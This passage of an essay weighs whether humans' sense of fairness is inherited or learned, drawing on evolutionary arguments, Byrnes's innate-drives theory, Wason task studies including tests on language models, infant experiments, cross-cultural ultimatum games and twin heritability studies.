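An agent good at predicting consequences could manage with instrumental fairness alone. Suppose that cheating a partner gains 3 but loses 60 in future cooperation if the partner finds out. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 5%. An ancestor who guessed 2% when the chance was really 10% would lose 3 on average by cheating. For someone who often makes such mistakes, a firm dislike of cheating works better than trying to calculate. Baumard, André and Sperber argued along these lines that the most efficient way to seem moral may be to be moral. But an agent that could estimate the chance accurately would do better without the dislike, because it could cheat only when the risk was low enough.

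Torsell's learners are similarly limited, because they choose the best demand for the current round and can't plan ahead. In a long enough relationship, an agent that could plan might demand 7.5 every time until a selfish partner learned to settle for 2.5. This would fail against a partner who subtracted more than half of the difference between the shares from the value of its own share, because that partner would rather get nothing than accept 2.5. The planner would then do best to demand 5. A strong dislike of unfairness thus protects agents that can't plan from those that can, but the planners are fair only because it gets them more.

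The evolutionary explanation is therefore compatible with a wide range of agents behaving fairly and far fewer valuing fairness for its own sake. It does not settle whether human genes provide a dislike of unequal shares directly or only more general tendencies that lead children to acquire one. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes the second in his theory of innate drives. Selection could have favoured either, because both produce adults who refuse bad deals and keep good partners.

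## The case that fairness is learned in childhood

Children have many chances to learn about sharing. They fight over toys, hear adults tell them to take turns, and find out that a playmate who always loses out stops coming to play. Some researchers think this kind of experience, combined with a general ability to learn, is enough to produce a sense of fairness.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that morality isn't innate. In his view, people build moral rules out of emotions that have other uses, such as anger, and culture strongly influences which rules they build. The psychologist Audun Dahl emphasises everyday interactions, in which adults encourage infants to help and object when the infants hurt someone, while the children gradually form their own views about how to treat people. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes argues against the common theory that humans genetically inherit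 mechanisms specialised for handling rules, and proposes an explanation based on cultural evolution.

These writers accept that a learner must start with senses, a memory and some things it finds pleasant or unpleasant, but they deny that any inherited part of the mind exists specifically for morality or norms. If they are right, another general learner could also acquire a sense of fairness from similar experience, even without human genes. The experience might have to be very similar, though. A child depends on other people for years and can't easily escape their displeasure, and a machine or an animal might learn little from the same lessons if it didn't mind what anyone thought of it.

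### Railton's account of ethical learning

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2020) compares learning about right and wrong with learning a language. He argues that infants hear an enormous amount of speech and learn from it by constantly predicting what comes next, whereas many linguists used to think that children hear too little speech to work out its grammar and so must inherit some of the grammar. He adds that AI systems have picked up grammatical structure from text with fairly generic learning methods.

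Railton thinks infants learn about people in much the same way. A baby's food and comfort depend on the adults around it, so it needs to predict what they will do, and its predictions improve once it can represent what they want and believe. This gives the child a view of events that isn't centred on the child. Railton compares it to a foraging animal's mental map, which records where things are as well as whether they are to the animal's left or right. A child with a good social map can understand that taking the last biscuit leaves a sister with none, and that the sister will mind.

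Railton argues that ethical judgement uses the same abilities. Imaging studies suggest that it relies on a brain network that people also use to remember, imagine the future and work out what others are thinking, rather than on the specialised region researchers once looked for. We would expect this if moral learning is part of general learning. But it doesn't rule out inherited moral tendencies, which could operate through a network that has other uses.

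A con artist also needs to understand other people's interests, so Railton has to explain why a child would care about them. He argues that learning depends on trust. An infant who refused to rely on its eyes until it had proof that they worked would never learn anything, and one who trusted no one without proof would likewise miss the experiences that show whom to trust. Good learners therefore begin by cooperating and become more selective later. Railton points out that toddlers help strangers without a reward, and that three- and four-year-olds will resist an adult's rule if they think it unfair.

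The argument explains why a learner should start out cooperative better than it explains why the learner should stay cooperative. Once a child knows it can safely exploit someone, cooperating with that person no longer helps it learn. Railton accepts that manipulative people can do well for a long time by taking advantage of ordinary people and practices. He replies that exploiting a community is different from building one, and that no known society consists mainly of manipulative people. His reply gives people a good reason to want fair neighbours, but it gives a successful exploiter little reason to change.

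Railton also thinks that an artificial system could respond to ethical considerations without having human emotions. It would need to model what others want and give their goals some weight of their own when it decides what to do. General learning might well teach the system to model what others want, but if the orthogonality thesis is true, it would not necessarily lead the system to give their goals that weight.

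### The child who learns never to steal

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed online how a child might come to value honesty for its own sake. Alexander began with the example of a child whose parents punish it for stealing. The child could learn "don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing", and most children seem to learn some of each. A few people learn only to avoid getting caught, but most acquire a real aversion to stealing, and some would not steal even if they had absolute power.

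Alexander suggested that ordinary learning could produce this aversion. A five-year-old tries both "never steal" and "steal when it is safe", but is so bad at judging when it is safe that it often gets caught. Suppose a stolen biscuit is worth 1 to the child, a punishment is worth −4, and the child eats the biscuit either way. If adults catch the child half of the time, each theft is worth 1 − 4 × 0.5, or −1 on average, so "never steal" is the better rule. By the age of 20, the same person might get caught only 10% of the time, and each theft would be worth 0.6 on average. But someone who never steals doesn't find this out, so they can keep following the rule after the risk of punishment has fallen.

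This resembles the argument that a firm dislike of cheating helped ancestors who were bad at judging how likely they were to be caught. But in Alexander's version, the dislike develops within one lifetime and needs no genes for honesty. A learning machine could also acquire this dislike if it started out incompetent and stopped experimenting before it became skilled.

Yudkowsky accepted that a child might learn to avoid a harmless red button in this way, but he didn't think a child learns not to steal in the same way. He argued that humans inherit a list of parts that a child can assemble into a morality, given the right experiences. These parts may even include an imperfect version of "unless I get caught", since children constantly test what they can get away with. He speculated that a child who never suffers for bad behaviour might conclude that it lives like a spoiled aristocrat, and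 grow up to act like one.

Yudkowsky gave three reasons for believing in inherited parts: people's skill at detecting cheaters, the field of experimental psychology more broadly, and the failure of the Soviet attempt to raise a selfless "New Soviet Human" through training. He thought the training failed because it called for motives that weren't on the list, though he called this a "facile answer". The Soviet attempt was hardly a controlled experiment, because children still grew up among ordinary parents and playmates and could learn from them. Its failure is some evidence that adults can't train children to want just anything, but it doesn't show that fairness in particular has an inherited basis.

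He also estimated how much information human genes can hold about the brain. The genome contains about 750 megabytes. If 90% of that is junk and a tenth of the rest directs the brain's wiring, then 7.5 megabytes must set up a brain with about 100 trillion connections. The percentages are rough guesses, but the genes can't specify most of what an adult knows. The estimate fits equally well with genes that specify a short list of moral parts and with a general learner that inherits only a few simple likes and dislikes.

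Alexander asked whether an artificial system with the same initial structure as a human brain, and the same experiences, would also learn "don't steal". Yudkowsky thought that nothing like current training methods would produce such a system, which is an objection about engineering. If a machine did have that structure, whether evolution or an engineer had put it there would not affect what the machine learned.

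### The Wason selection task

The evidence about cheaters comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1966. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to test the rule?

The answer is D and 7. The D card breaks the rule if its other side shows anything but a 3, and the 7 card breaks it if its other side shows a D. Many people choose D and 3, but the 3 card can't break the rule, because the rule doesn't say that only D cards have a 3. *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* puts the usual success rate at around 10%. In one experiment, even mathematics students and professional mathematicians solved an arbitrary version less than half the time.

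People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Each card now represents a person, with a drink on one side and an age on the other.

| Letter version | Drinking version | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|
| D | Beer | Yes, because the other side could break the rule |
| F | Soda | No, because the rule says nothing about this case |
| 3 | 25 | No, because this card satisfies the rule either way |
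| 7 | 16 | Yes, because the other side could break the rule |

The two versions have the same logical form, but *Reason and less*, an article on instinct and reasoning, reports that accuracy rises from about 6% with an arbitrary rule to about 80% with a rule like the drinking rule.

Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, explained the difference by evolution. In a social exchange, people may take a benefit only if they meet a requirement, and a cheater takes the benefit without meeting it. The right cards in the drinking version show someone taking the benefit (beer) and someone who fails the requirement (the 16-year-old), so a person who looks for possible cheaters will pick them without using logic. Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence*, add that exchange can evolve only if cooperators can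 detect cheaters, so they expected selection to have produced a specialised system, or module, for detecting them.

Cosmides and Tooby (2015) write that an organism with a powerful general intelligence wouldn't need a specialisation to take part in social exchange. They conclude that if humans have one anyway, human general intelligence must be relatively weak, if it exists at all. On this view, the specialisation helps to explain how humans came to be good at exchange.

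*Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* tested whether people find cheaters automatically, as one might expect if a module does it. Keeping a second task in mind didn't make people worse at finding cheaters, but it did make them worse at a version of the problem without a social exchange. This suggests that finding cheaters takes little effort. It doesn't show that the skill is inborn, because adults also read words automatically, and they had to learn to read.

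### Whether experience explains the result

The simplest alternative explanation is that people have seen many rules about drinking and very few about letters and numbers. Cosmides and Tooby (1992), in *Cognitive Adaptations for Social Exchange*, answered that a familiar subject isn't enough. People do badly with a rule that anyone who goes to Boston takes the subway, even though they know about cities and trains. Cosmides had also found that most people chose correctly when the rule was an invented custom, such as one requiring a man to have a facial tattoo to eat cassava root.

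A critic can reply that people draw on experience with kinds of rule rather than with particular subjects. Someone who hears the words "alcohol" and "under 18" can guess the rule and knows why it exists. Nobody could guess the rule about Boston, where plenty of people walk. So people with a shaky grasp of "if" can rely on common sense for the alcohol rule but not for the Boston rule. The tattoo rule is harder to explain this way, but it is still a permission with a condition attached, and any adult has come across thousands of those.

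The instructions differ as well. *A cheater-detection module*, a critique of the evolutionary reading, contrasts descriptive rules ("if P, then Q") with rules about what people must do ("if P, then must Q"). A D with a 7 on the back shows that the letter rule is false, whereas a 16-year-old with a beer has only broken the drinking rule. Looking for offenders is easier than testing a generalisation, whether or not the offence is cheating. People also do well with rules that involve no exchange, such as one requiring a nurse to wear gloves if there is blood. Some defenders of modules have responded by proposing another module for precautions, which protects the theory but makes it less simple.

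Language models offer a new way to test these explanations, because they have no evolved cheater detector. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave five models and some human participants newly written versions of the task, so that the models couldn't have memorised the answers. All five models did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, though for two of them the advantage was marginally significant. Among the human participants, only the slowest 15% to answer did better than chance, and only with realistic rules.

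Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 80 rules about what people must or mustn't do and 80 arbitrary descriptive rules. All nine did better on the first kind, by between 5 and 45 percentage points depending on the model and the prompt. One of the strongest models got all of these right, but only 70% of the arbitrary ones. The models also tended to make the well-known human mistake of choosing the cards that the rule mentions and overlooking the word "not".

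These results show that a learner without the proposed module can learn to reason better about social rules than about arbitrary ones, but not that humans learn it in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the models may be copying the reasoning of the people who wrote their training text, and some of those people's habits might come from a module. Alternatively, humans and models may both do better with realistic rules because both mostly encounter realistic situations. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, but they remove the main reason for treating the Wason results as proof of a module.

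Even if such a module were proven to exist, it would explain only part of a sense of fairness, because the Wason task measures whether people can find a violation, not whether they mind it.

### Byrnes's theory of innate drives

If learning supplies the concept of fairness, something else may have to make fair outcomes feel good. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that people have passed on norms since early in human history by approving of some behaviour and disapproving of other behaviour. This works only on a learner that finds approval rewarding. Steven Byrnes thinks humans find it rewarding because of their genes.

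Byrnes (2024), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, divides the brain into two systems. One, which includes the cortex (the brain's outer layer), starts out almost empty, like an untrained neural network, and learns all of a person's concepts from experience. The other consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its circuits are largely genetic. Its innate drives make up much of the brain's reward function, which scores outcomes as good or bad. A child has no inborn concept of chocolate cake, but eating cake triggers an innate reward for sweet food, and the child then wants cake. In Byrnes's theory, people come to want fairness in a similar way, but the rewards are social.

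#### How a fixed circuit can respond to other people

The theory has to explain how an inherited circuit could respond to a thought such as "my friend got less than I did". Children learn the concepts in that thought after birth, so genes can't specify which brain cells will represent them. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes suggests that the brain learns to predict its own innate reactions. A punch in the stomach makes a child cringe, so the brain learns to expect a cringe whenever the child thinks about getting punched. The thought of someone else getting punched is partly the same thought, so it triggers a weaker version of the same signal. A fixed circuit can respond to this signal without any concept of other people.

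The response doesn't have to be kind. In envy, for example, the signal that someone else is happy is unpleasant. Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, distinguishes four kinds of social reward, depending on whether the brain treats the other person as a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about oneself:

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about oneself |
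|---|---|---|
| Friend, or someone one admires | **Sympathy reward:** their happiness feels good and their suffering feels bad | **Approval reward:** their good opinion feels good and their bad opinion feels bad |
| Enemy | **Schadenfreude reward:** their suffering feels good | **Provocation reward:** picking a fight with them feels good |

#### From sympathy and approval to fairness

Byrnes lists the sense of fairness among the results of these drives but hasn't worked out in detail how it develops. The drives do suggest a plausible route. Suppose a girl cuts a cake and takes most of it, leaving her friend miserable and angry with her. Sympathy reward makes the friend's misery unpleasant for the girl, and approval reward makes the anger unpleasant too. When she cuts the next cake in half, her friend is pleased and an older cousin she admires praises her. After enough such episodes, the idea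 of equal shares feels good in itself, just as the idea of cake does.

This could also explain why she shares when nobody is watching. People can get a social reward just by thinking, for example when they realise that a remark from an hour ago was a compliment. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes suggests that most people imagine how they look to others so often, perhaps 10,000 times a day, that it amounts to an addiction. The girl can feel proud when she imagines her cousin seeing her share, and ashamed when she imagines her cousin seeing her steal. She can always imagine a witness, so "don't steal" feels different to her from "don't get caught".

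In Alexander's account, the child keeps the rule because it stops experimenting. Byrnes thinks instead that people go on trying out different ways of behaving well into adulthood, and that a learned desire fades unless rewards continue to support it. In his view, an honest adult is honest because dishonesty still feels bad. He cites heritability research, which he takes to show that adults from the same culture differ more because of their innate drives than because of how their parents raised them.

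Neither sympathy nor approval obviously makes people resent a small share, so that resentment needs a different source. In the comments on *Social drives 2*, Byrnes describes parents who have to choose one dinner for two sisters. Alice wants pizza, and Beth argues for sushi. Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice's brain moves Beth from "friend" towards "enemy", and Alice becomes angry and inclined to punish her. A responder in the ultimatum game might reject a low offer for the same reason. Byrnes acknowledges that he hasn't worked out how the brain turns a friend into an enemy.

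Byrnes was answering a commenter who doubted that approval could explain why people punish those who break norms. If nobody punished dishonesty yet, punishing it wouldn't win you approval, because it wouldn't show anyone that you valued honesty. Byrnes replied that punishment begins with ordinary anger like Alice's. Once everyone has learned that people get angry about things they consider bad, getting angry at a liar becomes a way to impress those who admire honesty. This could explain why bystanders punish unfairness that doesn't harm them.

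#### What the drives leave open

Nothing in these drives refers to equality. Approval reward makes people want whatever their friends and idols admire, which Byrnes says could be honesty, ruthlessness or baggy jeans. The same drives could lead people to believe in equal shares in one community and in merit in another. In a group that admired gaining an advantage over others, they might produce neither belief. The theory therefore accommodates cultural differences well, but it also means that innate drives alone don't guarantee fairness.

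Sympathy isn't reliably fair either. It can lead someone to help the person in front of them at the expense of someone else. It is also weaker towards people who seem unimportant and turns into its opposite towards enemies. Sympathy makes another person's suffering unpleasant to think about, which gives people a motive to look away or decide that the victim deserved it. For example, someone who takes most of the cake may find it easier to believe that the others weren't hungry than to give some back.

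The evidence for the theory is mostly indirect. A 2023 study, cited in an essay in the magazine Asterisk, found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This is what we would expect if genes specify many drives in those regions and leave the cortex to learn. Researchers have also found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact afterwards. But nobody has identified the cells that would sort people into friends and enemies, and, according to the essay, Byrnes's proposals about particular social instincts still lack biological detail.

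### What would count against each view

The general-learning view would be hard to defend if infants objected to unfair shares before they could have learned to, or if fairness took the same form in every culture however adults raised their children. It would also count against the view if an artificial system learned as well as a child, lived among people for years and depended on them, but still treated fairness only as a means to other things. General learning and social experience would then not be enough to produce a sense of fairness.

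The case for a cheater-detection module would be weaker if people were just as good at reasoning about rules unrelated to cheating when those rules were equally sensible and the instructions equally clear. It would also be weaker if skill at detecting cheaters grew steadily with practice at making and enforcing agreements, or if no injury or inherited condition ever damaged that skill without also damaging reasoning about other rules.

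Byrnes's theory would be wrong if a learner with no social drives came to care about fairness for its own sake, or if people who felt little sympathy and didn't mind disapproval cared about it as much as everyone else. Evidence that humans inherit a concept of equal shares in the cortex would also weaken the theory, because Byrnes thinks the cortex learns its concepts from scratch.

Byrnes and Railton both cite psychopathy, which might help to decide between them. Railton notes that psychopaths often have trouble paying attention, controlling impulses and foreseeing bad outcomes for themselves as well as others, which suggests that moral learning and general learning fail together. Byrnes thinks some psychopaths lack the drive to feel liked, much as some people barely feel hunger. A useful test case would be someone who had an ordinary childhood, learned everything else normally and could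 explain exactly why a division was unfair, but had never cared. Railton would have difficulty explaining such a person, while Byrnes would expect a few to exist.

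## What children and different cultures show

If a sense of fairness appears early and in every society, that suggests it is inherited, while late appearance or variation between societies suggests it is learned. Neither age nor universality is conclusive alone, because an inherited trait such as a beard can appear late, and people in every society learn that fire burns. The findings also depend on which part of fairness researchers measure, because a child can expect equal shares long before giving anything up for them.

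### Infants who watch unequal divisions

Researchers study whether infants expect equal divisions by timing how long they look at them, on the assumption that infants look longer at events they didn't expect. In a typical experiment, an infant watches a cartoon animal hand out strawberries or coloured disks to two others, either equally or unequally. Infants usually look longer at the unequal division, which suggests that they expected an equal one. According to *Social Influences on Early Fairness Expectations in Toddlers*, researchers have found this in infants as young as four months.

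*Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* (Surian, Parise and Geraci, 2025) reviews these experiments and argues that infants may have a core concept of justice. Psychologists use "core" for concepts that appear very early and may be innate, such as object and number. Several control conditions suggest that infants respond to more than visual asymmetry. They don't look longer at unequal piles when an experimenter merely reveals the piles and nobody hands anything out. They also don't favour the fair distributor when the recipients are lifeless puppets, otherwise identical to the moving ones.

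Toddlers also seem to consider merit and what the person giving rewards knows. In one experiment, a woman asked two people to tidy a room and rewarded both equally, though only one did the work. Toddlers generally expected rewards to match effort, but they showed no such expectation when she couldn't tell who had worked.

Other experiments measure preferences. Infants more often reach for a character who divided things equally than for one who didn't, and toddlers are more willing to help fair characters and share toys with them. In a study of four-month-olds, the characters tried and failed to hand things out, but the infants still looked more at the one who had tried to be fair.

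Surian and colleagues think four months is too early for children to have learned fairness by playing with one another, but they call the evidence only "initial support". The psychologist Susan Carey, whom they quote, doubts that evolution gave people a detector for justice any more than for electrons. Another psychologist, Elizabeth Spelke, thinks infants' more general knowledge of agents and social relationships could explain the results.

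#### Expecting equality and thinking it right

An infant who expects an equal division may think that people ought to divide things equally, or may only have noticed that they usually do. Looking longer at an unequal division isn't enough to show disapproval, because infants also look longer when a ball seems to pass through a wall.

In a review, Surian and colleagues look for signs that infants connect unfairness with blame. Ten-month-olds were surprised when a character rewarded an unfair distributor, but only if that character had seen the unfair division. Nine-month-olds were surprised when a bystander hit the fair distributor, rather than the unfair one, with a stick. At 17 months, toddlers expected a leader to step in when a group member took too much, but didn't expect this of an ordinary member. Surian and colleagues concede that these results are only weak evidence of a sense of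 obligation, because people also punish those they dislike.

Toddlers also expect some unfair behaviour. They expect a distributor to favour members of its own group when there isn't enough for everyone. They also look longer when a distributor favours a subordinate over a dominant individual, perhaps because they expect the powerful to get more. These expectations look like knowledge of how people behave, though Surian and colleagues suggest that the toddlers may have looked longer at the favoured subordinate scene because they were wondering what the dominant character would do next.

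The only published test in small-scale, non-Western societies also points to learning. Meristo and Zeidler (2022), in *Cross-cultural differences in early expectations about third party resource distribution*, showed equal and unequal divisions to 54 infants aged 12 to 20 months from Sweden and two Kenyan ethnic groups, the Samburu and the Kikuyu. Swedish infants looked longer at the unequal division. Samburu infants looked longer at the equal one, as if they had expected inequality, and Kikuyu infants looked equally long at both. The groups averaged only 18 infants, so the result needs repeating. If it is correct, the expectation of equality is not universal even in the second year of life.

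Experience might also explain differences within a society. Surian and colleagues cite evidence that infants' reactions to unfair divisions are related to their own willingness to share at 15 months, and that early experience of sharing predicts later reactions. These findings are compatible with either view, because practice could also strengthen an inherited expectation.

#### Failed replications

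The choice experiments resemble a 2007 study of helping by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom. Infants watched a puppet struggle to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. At both six and ten months, most infants then reached for the helper.

*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* offered a simpler explanation, that infants liked whichever character they associated with an attractive event. The climber bounced at the top of the hill after the helper had pushed it up, and infants may enjoy bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied with experiments that compared the effects of the bouncing and the direction of the climber's gaze. The climber's gaze towards the top of the hill, which shows what it wants, drove the preference for helpers.

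Other laboratories have had trouble finding the preference. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the experiment with animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin. Of their 32 infants, 16 chose the helper, as expected by chance. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, a study from 2026, lists this among five failed replications but reports that infants in its own experiment looked more at helpers. Looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach.

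These replications tested helping rather than sharing, so they don't directly refute the fairness studies. But they show that infants' choices can be unreliable evidence. Few groups have studied whether infants prefer fair characters in their first year. Hamlin and a colleague concluded in 2022 that this preference appears only in the second year. The studies that Surian and colleagues cite against this conclusion are largely their own, so repeating them in many laboratories would be especially valuable.

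### What children give up for equality

Three-year-olds who have known about equal shares since infancy are still reluctant to provide them. Ernst Fehr, Helen Bernhard and Bettina Rockenbach published an experiment in 2008 with 229 Swiss children aged three to eight. Each child decided how to divide sweets with another child who wasn't present. One option always gave each child one sweet, while the alternative varied:

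| Alternative to one sweet each | What choosing equality shows |
|---|---|
| One for oneself, none for the other | Avoiding a lead, at no cost |
| One for oneself, two for the other | Avoiding falling behind, at no cost |
| Two for oneself, none for the other | Giving up a sweet for the other child |

About 9% of the three- and four-year-olds gave up a sweet, compared with 45% of the seven- and eight-year-olds. By that age, most children also chose an equal split when they lost nothing by it, even if this stopped the other child from getting an extra sweet, which generosity would not explain. The children were also more generous to those from their own school or playgroup, so they were not fully impartial.

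Children expect equal shares several years before they will give anything up to make shares equal, which separates understanding fairness from caring about it. Some of the delay may come from weak self-control, since a three-year-old may want to share a sweet and still be unable to resist eating it. But a child who only knows that people usually share equally would also keep the sweet.

#### Playing without a partner

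In a study in Boston parks, McAuliffe and colleagues used their Inequity Game to rule out the possibility that children refuse small shares to make the experimenter offer more. They tested 124 pairs of children aged four to nine. The experimenter chose the division in half of the rounds, and a shuffled card determined it in the other half. Children refused equally often in both cases, although most understood that the experimenter couldn't predict the cards.

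Another 201 children played the version without a partner, and many still refused the smaller share. Among those aged six and over, refusals became less frequent in later rounds, as if the disappointment wore off. McAuliffe and colleagues report no such decline among children with a partner.

Refusing the larger share, which children did almost only when a partner was present, might have evolved as a way to keep useful partners or help relatives. Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues (2023) tested both possibilities with 120 Finnish children aged four to eight in *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion*. Even five-year-olds preferred to throw something away rather than keep more than another child. The children also divided five erasers between themselves, a sibling, a peer and a stranger, and could only divide them equally by throwing one away.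 If refusing the larger share evolved to help relatives, children should have favoured the sibling. If it evolved to win returned favours, they should have favoured the peer over the stranger. The researchers found neither pattern, so the experiment doesn't support either explanation, though an evolved motive need not always track its original benefit so closely.

### Seven societies

In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) used the Inequity Game to test 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. They used the same apparatus and procedure in every country.

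Children in all seven societies came to refuse the smaller share by middle childhood, though the starting age varied. They refused the larger share only in the United States, Canada and Uganda. The Ugandan result was surprising because it means the difference is not simply between rich Western countries and the rest.

The obvious interpretation is that people everywhere object to getting less, while some cultures also teach children to object to getting more. *A focus on fairness* (Reuell, 2015) reports that Felix Warneken, the study's senior author, suggested children in the three countries may be "pushed towards" this second objection early on. In the other four, it might appear in adulthood, when people take part in more economic exchange. The researchers studied only children and young adolescents, so they could not tell whether the objection develops later in those four countries or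 not at all.

Their evidence for a universal is also limited. They chose sites where collaborators already had access, and none of the seven groups were hunter-gatherers. Every child played with a partner, so the study can't separate dislike of getting less than someone else from disappointment at missing a bigger pile. In Boston, that disappointment explained part of the refusal of small shares, and the same may be true elsewhere. The response common to all seven societies could therefore be a dislike of doing worse than one might have done, made stronger by seeing someone else do better.

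Children also differ in the standard of fairness they apply. Surian and colleagues cite research in which children in many cultures preferred equality. As a second choice, American children favoured merit, while children elsewhere sometimes favoured need.

### Working together and drawing lots

An adult provides the sweets in these games, and nobody has earned them. Engelmann and Tomasello think this makes children look less fair than they are. They believe children first become fair when they produce something together, which follows from Tomasello's theory that fairness evolved among people who foraged together.

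In some experiments, two children had to pull together to bring rewards within reach, and one then got more than the other. Three-year-olds disliked getting either more or less than their partner. They refused the division, gave away some of their own share or asked their partner to share. They did this much less when they found the rewards on entering a room or when each child had worked separately. Children of the same age also gave more to a partner who had done more of the work, and they excluded children who had done none.

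Three-year-olds who received less usually objected, often with a mild remark like "I only have one", and the partner almost always responded by evening out the shares. The children didn't object when a partner took exactly half, so they weren't just asking for more. In another study, children used words like "should" whether the unfair division harmed them or somebody else.

Children also care how a division comes about. In one experiment, three- and five-year-olds ended up with five items each, either because a partner had given them five from a pile of ten or because the partner had taken five from the child's pile. The children were afterwards more generous to a partner who had given than to one who had taken. From the age of five, children accepted a smaller share if a fair spinning wheel had assigned it, and those who lost still called the procedure fair.

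Engelmann and Tomasello conclude that children want equal respect more than equal amounts. This explains why a child might accept bad luck but not a greedy partner. Fehr and Schmidt's formula, which includes only amounts, would treat the two cases alike. But the evidence doesn't show that this preference is innate. A three-year-old has heard adults say "share" many times, often about toys that several children are using together. Engelmann and Tomasello themselves think that children learn to see others as equals by working with them, so experience matters a lot even in an evolutionary account.

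Surian and colleagues tell a story that fits either view. One of them was taking his daughter to kindergarten when she complained that the teacher had favourites. He asked why the teacher, as the boss, shouldn't have them. His daughter answered that the other children would feel bad. Evidently she had either learned that authority doesn't make something fair or never believed that it did.

### Adults in small-scale societies

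For a long time, nearly all players of the ultimatum game were university students. Around 2000, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and a team of field researchers ran it in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. No society fit the textbook model of selfish players, but behavior varied much more than anyone had found among students. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the sum among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to more than half among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia.

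Responders differed as well. The Machiguenga hardly ever rejected an offer, however low, while some people among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected offers of more than half. In those societies, accepting a large gift can create an obligation to the giver, so a generous offer from a stranger may be unwelcome. Natural Rationality's *The Ultimatum Game* (2007) summarises the results as showing that people differed more between groups than within them. One would expect this if they had learned local customs.

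Offers tended to be higher in societies where people bought and sold more in markets, and where they gained more from working with people outside the family. Whaling in Lamalera takes a large crew, which follows detailed rules for dividing the catch, while Machiguenga families produce most of what they need themselves. A person's wealth, age or sex did not consistently predict what they offered.

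The link with markets may exist because trade teaches people to deal fairly with strangers, or because societies with norms of fair dealing develop markets more easily. Players may also have interpreted an unfamiliar game through familiar practices. Some of the Orma, herders in Kenya, recognised a related game about contributing to a common fund as similar to their custom of collecting money for a school or a road. If players did this, their offers depended on which custom came to mind as well as how much they cared about fairness. A correlation across 15 societies can't separate these explanations.

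The results are hard to explain by genes alone, because nobody has found genetic differences that would account for whale hunters offering twice as much as Amazonian farmers. Bargaining logic fits better in one respect, because the Machiguenga had little reason to offer more when responders would accept almost anything. But it doesn't explain why their responders were so accepting, or why responders in other societies turned down offers of more than half.

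### Twins and the ultimatum game

Differences between individuals within one society may still be partly genetic, and twins offer a way to find out. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twin grow up in equally similar surroundings, then

r(identical) = A + C

r(fraternal) = A/2 + C

Here r is the correlation between twins, A is the proportion of variation due to genes (the heritability), and C is the proportion due to surroundings that both twins share. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

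A = 2 × (r(identical) − r(fraternal))

If the correlations were 0.40 and 0.20, for example, the heritability would be 0.40 and C would be zero. The remaining 60% of the variation would come from experiences that only one twin had and measurement error.

Björn Wallace and colleagues applied this method to the ultimatum game in 2007. According to National Geographic's *Genes affect our likelihood to punish unfair play*, they tested 329 pairs of Swedish twins and attributed 42% of the variation in responders' behaviour to genes and very little to shared upbringing. The same study found no genetic influence on what proposers offered, according to *The influence of dopaminergic gene variants on decision making* (Reuter, Felten and colleagues, 2013). Offers depend partly on a guess about what the other player will accept, and perhaps most Swedes make the same guess.

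*Substantial Heritability Underlies Fairness Norm Adaptation Capability and its Neural Basis* (Jin, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested 93 pairs of young twins in Beijing. Each twin responded to 48 proposals that gave them between 4% and 50% of the money. A mathematical model separated the share a person initially considered fair, how strongly they reacted to anything less, and how quickly they adjusted their standard to the offers they saw (their learning rate). For example, someone who expects 40%, is offered 20% and has a learning rate of 0.3 lowers their standard to 40 − 0.3 × 20, or 34%. The heritability was 0.41 for the initial standard, 0.32 for the strength of the reaction and 0.36 for the learning rate.

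The heritability of the learning rate is the most interesting of these, because it means that genes may influence how readily people pick up local standards as well as how strict they are to begin with. Inheritance and learning would then be parts of the same process. But 93 pairs is a small sample for estimating heritability, and even the larger Swedish samples don't allow precise estimates, according to a study that Wallace co-wrote. Some fairness-related behaviour also seems less heritable. In *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games* (2015), Hiraishi, Shikishima and colleagues had twins decide how much to contribute to a group, and found relatively small genetic effects, which were greater when the others had contributed a lot.

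The method also counts some of the effect of upbringing as genetic if parents and friends treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins.

#### What heritability does not show

Heritability measures how much of the variation in a trait comes from genetic differences between people, not why people have the trait. Humans have two legs because of their genes, but most people with fewer have lost one through accident or disease, so the heritability of the number of legs is close to zero. Conversely, differences in how much coffee people drink are partly genetic, although humans did not evolve to drink coffee. In a passage quoted by Natural Rationality, Wallace and colleagues say of their own result that heritability gives no direct evidence about how fairness evolved.

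A heritability estimate also applies only to the population it comes from. The Swedish twins all grew up in Sweden, so anything Swedish culture taught them all could not show up as a difference between families. Shared upbringing can therefore matter little within Sweden even if there are large differences between Sweden and the Peruvian Amazon.

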